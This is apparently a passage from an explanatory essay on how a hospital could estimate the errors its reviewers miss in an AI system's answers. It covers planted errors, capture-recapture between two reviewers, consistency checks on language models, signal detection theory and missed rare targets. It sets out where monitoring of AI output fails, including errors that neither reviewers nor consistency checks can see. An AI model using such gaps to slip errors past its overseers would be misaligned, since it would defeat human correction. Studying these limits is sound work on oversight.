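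4. Compare their verdicts with what the trial found.

A trial that counted deaths could show that both the system and the experts were wrong about the marker. Using results the system has not seen also prevents it from repeating an answer from its training data, which is a risk with exam questions. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that questions like theirs are common on the web, so their model had in a sense been trained on the task.

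Finished research has weaknesses as an answer key too. A single trial can be wrong by chance, and a well-argued prediction can fail for reasons nobody could have foreseen, so the hospital would need many trials before it could blame the reviewers. Few trials will be recent enough, and the reviewers may have already heard the results at a conference. The trials would also test predictions about only one drug at a time. For advice such as "run this study instead of that one", finished research usually shows only the results of the study that was run.

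## Estimate how many errors remain

In everyday work, the hospital has no answer key. Suppose the AI system answers 1,000 questions in a year and gets 50 of them wrong. Suppose also that the reviewers perform like EduPanel's experts, who caught 44% of planted errors and flagged 10% of correct ratings. They will flag 22 of the wrong answers and 95 of the 950 correct ones, which makes 117 flags. The other 28 wrong answers will be among the 883 that the reviewers accept.

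The hospital can investigate all 117 flags and learn that 22 were deserved, but it cannot see the 28. The number of flags alone is a poor guide. If N is the number of answers, F the number of flags, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the number of wrong answers is on average

W = (F − fN)/(c − f)

With the right rates, this gives (117 − 100)/0.34, or 50. If the hospital believed the false alarm rate was 9%, it would get 77, and if it believed 11%, 21. Most of the flags are false alarms, so a small mistake about the false alarm rate changes the estimate a lot.

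It is safer to investigate the flags and divide the number of confirmed errors by the catch rate. Here that is 22/0.44, which is 50 again. But the hospital needs to know its own reviewers' catch rate on answers like these.

### Plant errors among the real ones

One way to measure the catch rate is to add known errors to the reviewers' normal work. Mills proposed this for software in 1972, according to Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. The hospital could do it as follows:

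1. Someone who won't review the answers collects errors that the AI system made in the past and that the hospital later corrected.
2. They put similar errors into 25 extra answers. If they change a dose, they change it everywhere it appears, so that a contradiction doesn't give it away.
3. They keep a private list of the errors and mix the 25 answers in with the others.
4. The reviewers work as usual. They know that some errors are planted, but not which.
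5. The hospital counts how many planted errors the reviewers found, then removes all 25 answers before anyone can act on them.

If the reviewers find 11 of the 25 planted errors, the catch rate is 44%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points because so few errors were planted. A catch rate of 54% would mean about 41 real errors in total, and one of 34% would mean about 65. With 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 45 to 56.

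The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Musa and colleagues argued in 1984 that errors planted in software are much easier to find. If the reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors but only 44% of the real ones, the hospital would divide the 22 real errors they found by 0.8 and conclude that there were about 28 in total, with 6 remaining. There would actually be 50 in total, with 28 remaining.

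Reusing genuine mistakes helps. In NASA experiments that Briand and colleagues reanalysed, the planted errors were ones that people had made while writing the documents or had discovered later in development. But people had already found all of these errors, so they may still be easier to detect than those that remain. Persuasive errors are also hard to imitate, so the hospital could have the AI system write the argument for each planted claim as fluently as it usually writes.

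Nobody can knowingly plant a shared bias, such as the belief about the blood marker.

If the hospital keeps planting errors, it can also see whether its reviewers are getting better or worse. With ten planted errors a month, each month's catch rate would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the hospital should compare half-years rather than months. It should also replace the planted errors whenever it changes AI systems.

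### Compare what two reviewers found

In 1973 Basin suggested using a second tester instead of planted errors. The hospital treats the errors the first tester finds as the known ones and checks how many of them the second tester also finds. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then see what share of the next catch is marked.

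Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in the heart failure report, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If they found half of all the errors, there must be 30. In general,

estimated total = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors)/errors both found

The two reviewers found 25 different errors between them (20 + 15 − 10), so an estimated 5 remain.

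The reviewers need to work separately, and someone needs to remove false alarms and match different descriptions of the same error. If each list also contained five false alarms that the other did not, the estimate would rise to 25 × 20/10, or 50.

The formula also assumes that one reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other found it. The table shows what happens when this assumption is false. In every row the report contains 50 errors, and the figures are averages.

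| Situation | Each reviewer finds | Both find | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Really remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each finds 40% of errors, all equally hard | 20 | 8 | 50 | 18 | 18 |
| Each finds 80% of 25 easy errors and 20% of 25 hard ones | 25 | 17 | 37 | 4 | 17 |
| Neither can see 10 of the errors, and each finds half of the rest | 20 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Each finds 80% of 25 errors in their own field and 20% of 25 in the other's | 25 | 8 | 78 | 36 | 8 |

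In the second row, the two lists overlap because both reviewers found the easy errors, but the formula's result implies that they found nearly everything. In the third row, the 10 invisible errors don't affect any number in the formula. The estimate would still be 40 if there were 100 of them. The method therefore can't estimate how many errors neither reviewer could have seen, such as the belief in the blood marker.

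The last row is a problem for a hospital that divides its report among specialists. The statistician and the pharmacologist find different errors because they know different things, so the formula overestimates how many errors remain. The hospital would need two statisticians to check the statistics and two pharmacologists to check the pharmacology.

### What happened in software inspections

In software engineering, Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on eight documents from the NASA experiments, each describing what a program should do and containing 15 to 29 known errors. Six to eight professionals had read each document separately. The researchers formed every possible team of two or more readers and compared each team's estimate with the true number of errors. They tried six formulas, some of which allow for differences in how hard errors are to find or in how able readers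 are.

The estimates were generally too low. The researchers wanted a typical error of at most 20% and no wild estimates, and no formula met that standard with fewer than four readers. They recommended the jackknife estimator, which allows for some errors being harder to find than others. It worked acceptably with four or more readers, but with three its estimates were typically 27% too low. Some other formulas were closer on average with three readers, but occasionally gave an estimate several times the true number.

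Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method estimates too few errors, and tested a correction. Readers looked for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text. The researchers separated the mistakes that many readers had found from those that few had found, and made an estimate for each group. Briand and colleagues report that one way of separating the mistakes reduced the underestimate but did not remove it, and another produced an overestimate.

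An inaccurate estimate may still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, point out that a team usually only needs to decide whether to inspect a document again. Suppose a team wants to find at least 57% of errors, the average for software inspections in a review the paper cites. If it has found 20 of 30 errors (67%) but estimates the total at 24, which is 20% too low, it will think it has found 83%. It will still be right to stop, because 67% is above its target. If it had found only 15 of the 30, the same estimate would make 50% look like 63%, and the team would stop too early.

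They simulated 48,000 inspections by two people, varying the readers' ability and the difficulty of the errors. The best formula for this decision was Chapman's, which adds one to each count before multiplying and dividing, then subtracts one from the result. For the lists of 20 and 15, it gives 21 × 16/11 − 1, or 29.5. It also gives an answer when the lists don't overlap, where the ordinary formula divides by zero. Using it led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. But these readers were simulated, and the real ones in Briand and colleagues' data did poorly in pairs.

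The hospital should therefore treat an estimate from two reviewers as the minimum number of errors remaining, if both could judge everything they read. An estimate of 5 is a good reason to look again, but the hospital shouldn't stop checking just because the estimate is zero.

### Ask questions whose answers must agree

The hospital can also find errors without knowing any right answers, by asking the AI system related questions. If it predicts that the drug will prevent 10 admissions in the first year but only 8 over the first two years, at least one figure must be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using such contradictions to test systems that are more capable than the people checking them.

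Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. Once there are no pawns on the board and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. When they did this to 200,000 positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. An amateur could see that at least one of the two evaluations was wrong without knowing which. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions for each evaluation made such failures three to seven times rarer, so exposing a mistake in a stronger system takes more checks.

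Language models contradicted themselves far more often. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, for the probability that it would not. In 11% of cases, the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did this in 53% of cases. In a test of bail decisions on 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused bail to 78 suspects but granted it when the same suspect had a worse criminal record.

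A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. The original answer may be right and the answer to the extra question wrong. This holds only if the questions are related in the way the hospital thinks, since rewording a question can slightly change its meaning and so change the right answer.

Some consistency checks predict accuracy better than others. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) compares several AI models' consistency on forecasting questions with their accuracy. The best check used conditional probabilities. Suppose the hospital's system gives an 80% chance that the drug lowers the blood marker in patients aged 79, and a 75% chance that they live longer if the marker falls. The chance of both must be 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. If the system says 40%, it has made a mistake. On one set of questions, models that failed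 this kind of check more badly also forecast worse, with a correlation of 0.92. For the check that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, the correlation was about 0.6 on that set and slightly negative on another.

These correlations compare whole models, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to agree with each other, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster could pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything. In the hospital's example, the system could correct its estimate from 40% to 60% and still be wrong about the marker.

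In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) of the investment company Vanguard measured how many errors are consistent in this way. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions with known answers, mostly from professional exams. They asked each question in several versions, for example reworded, translated or with irrelevant facts added. They counted the answers to a question as consistent if they scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 means every version got the same answer.

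| | Answers varied | Answers consistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 801 | 1,213 | 2,014 |
| Correct | 1,577 | 19,579 | 21,156 |

If the hospital flagged every answer that varied, it would have a catch rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 7% on these questions. These rates are close to the 44% and 10% of EduPanel's experts, which is useful for a check that needs no reviewer. But the check would miss the 60% of wrong answers that were consistent, and in 78% of those the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

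A second model would reveal only some of these errors, because the two models shared about three and a half times as many consistent errors as Zhang and colleagues would have expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small sample against known answers before relying on consistency in a new subject. Similarly, the hospital could have its best experts thoroughly recheck a random sample of the answers that passed. If 28 of 883 are wrong, a sample of 100 would contain about three wrong answers.

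### Separate ability from readiness to flag

Suppose the hospital warns its reviewers that missed errors can kill patients, and their catch rate rises from 44% to 60%. They may have become better at recognising errors, or they may just be flagging more of everything, whether or not it is wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these two explanations.

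The theory assumes that each answer seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong answers seem more suspicious on average, but some correct answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer flags every answer above a certain threshold of suspicion. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

In the simplest version, the impressions from correct answers and those from wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width. The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong answers from correct ones, whatever their threshold:

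d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes −1.28 and 44% becomes −0.15. For reviewers with a catch rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 10%, d′ is −0.15 + 1.28, or 1.13. A reviewer who can't tell errors from correct work at all has a d′ of zero.

If the warning also raised the false alarm rate from 10% to 19%, d′ would still be 1.13. The reviewers would flag more work without getting better at telling errors from correct work. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors with 10% false alarms has a d′ of 1.96, so that reviewer is better at telling them apart.

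As with the number of flags that should count, the best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. It also depends on how rare errors are. A reviewer should flag an answer when

how many times likelier the impression is if the answer is wrong > (correct answers/wrong answers) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a missed error)

With 950 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, the first ratio on the right is 19. The table shows the best thresholds for reviewers with a d′ of 1.13.

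| A missed error costs as much as | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 2% | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 false alarms | 50% | 13% | 25 | 122 |
| 100 false alarms | 98% | 82% | 49 | 776 |

Reviewers who only wanted to be right as often as possible would let 49 of the 50 errors through. The hospital should therefore tell its reviewers how much harm a missed error does, and not praise them for accuracy alone.

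A single d′ can also hide large differences in how well a reviewer detects different kinds of error. The lawyer may have a d′ of 2 for contradictions in the text and zero for faulty statistics. Changing the threshold for flagging a page would not help with the statistics, because flagging more pages would catch more of those errors only by chance.

### People miss more errors when errors are rare

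People seem to search differently when there is little to find. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people often miss rare targets in images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did. It also cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images.

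Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, note that people also decide faster that nothing is there when targets are rare, so they may be giving up too soon. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention. Drifting attention should affect all targets alike, but when people in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* looked for two kinds of target at once, they missed the rarer kind more often, so expectations probably matter too.

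The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also raised false alarms, as expected if people had lowered their threshold for reporting a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test images did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards, but a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward.

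All these people were looking for objects in images. The effect may be smaller or larger when reviewers spend two weeks reading an argument. The hospital can find out by giving some reviewers a batch in which 2% of answers contain planted errors and others a batch in which 30% do, with the same kinds of error in both.

Until it has done so, the hospital should be careful with catch rates from tests in which errors were common, including its own sandwiching test. If it plants many errors in March and none in April, March's catch rate may be too high for April. It can avoid this by planting errors at a low, steady rate all year, so that it measures reviewers under the same conditions in which it relies on them.
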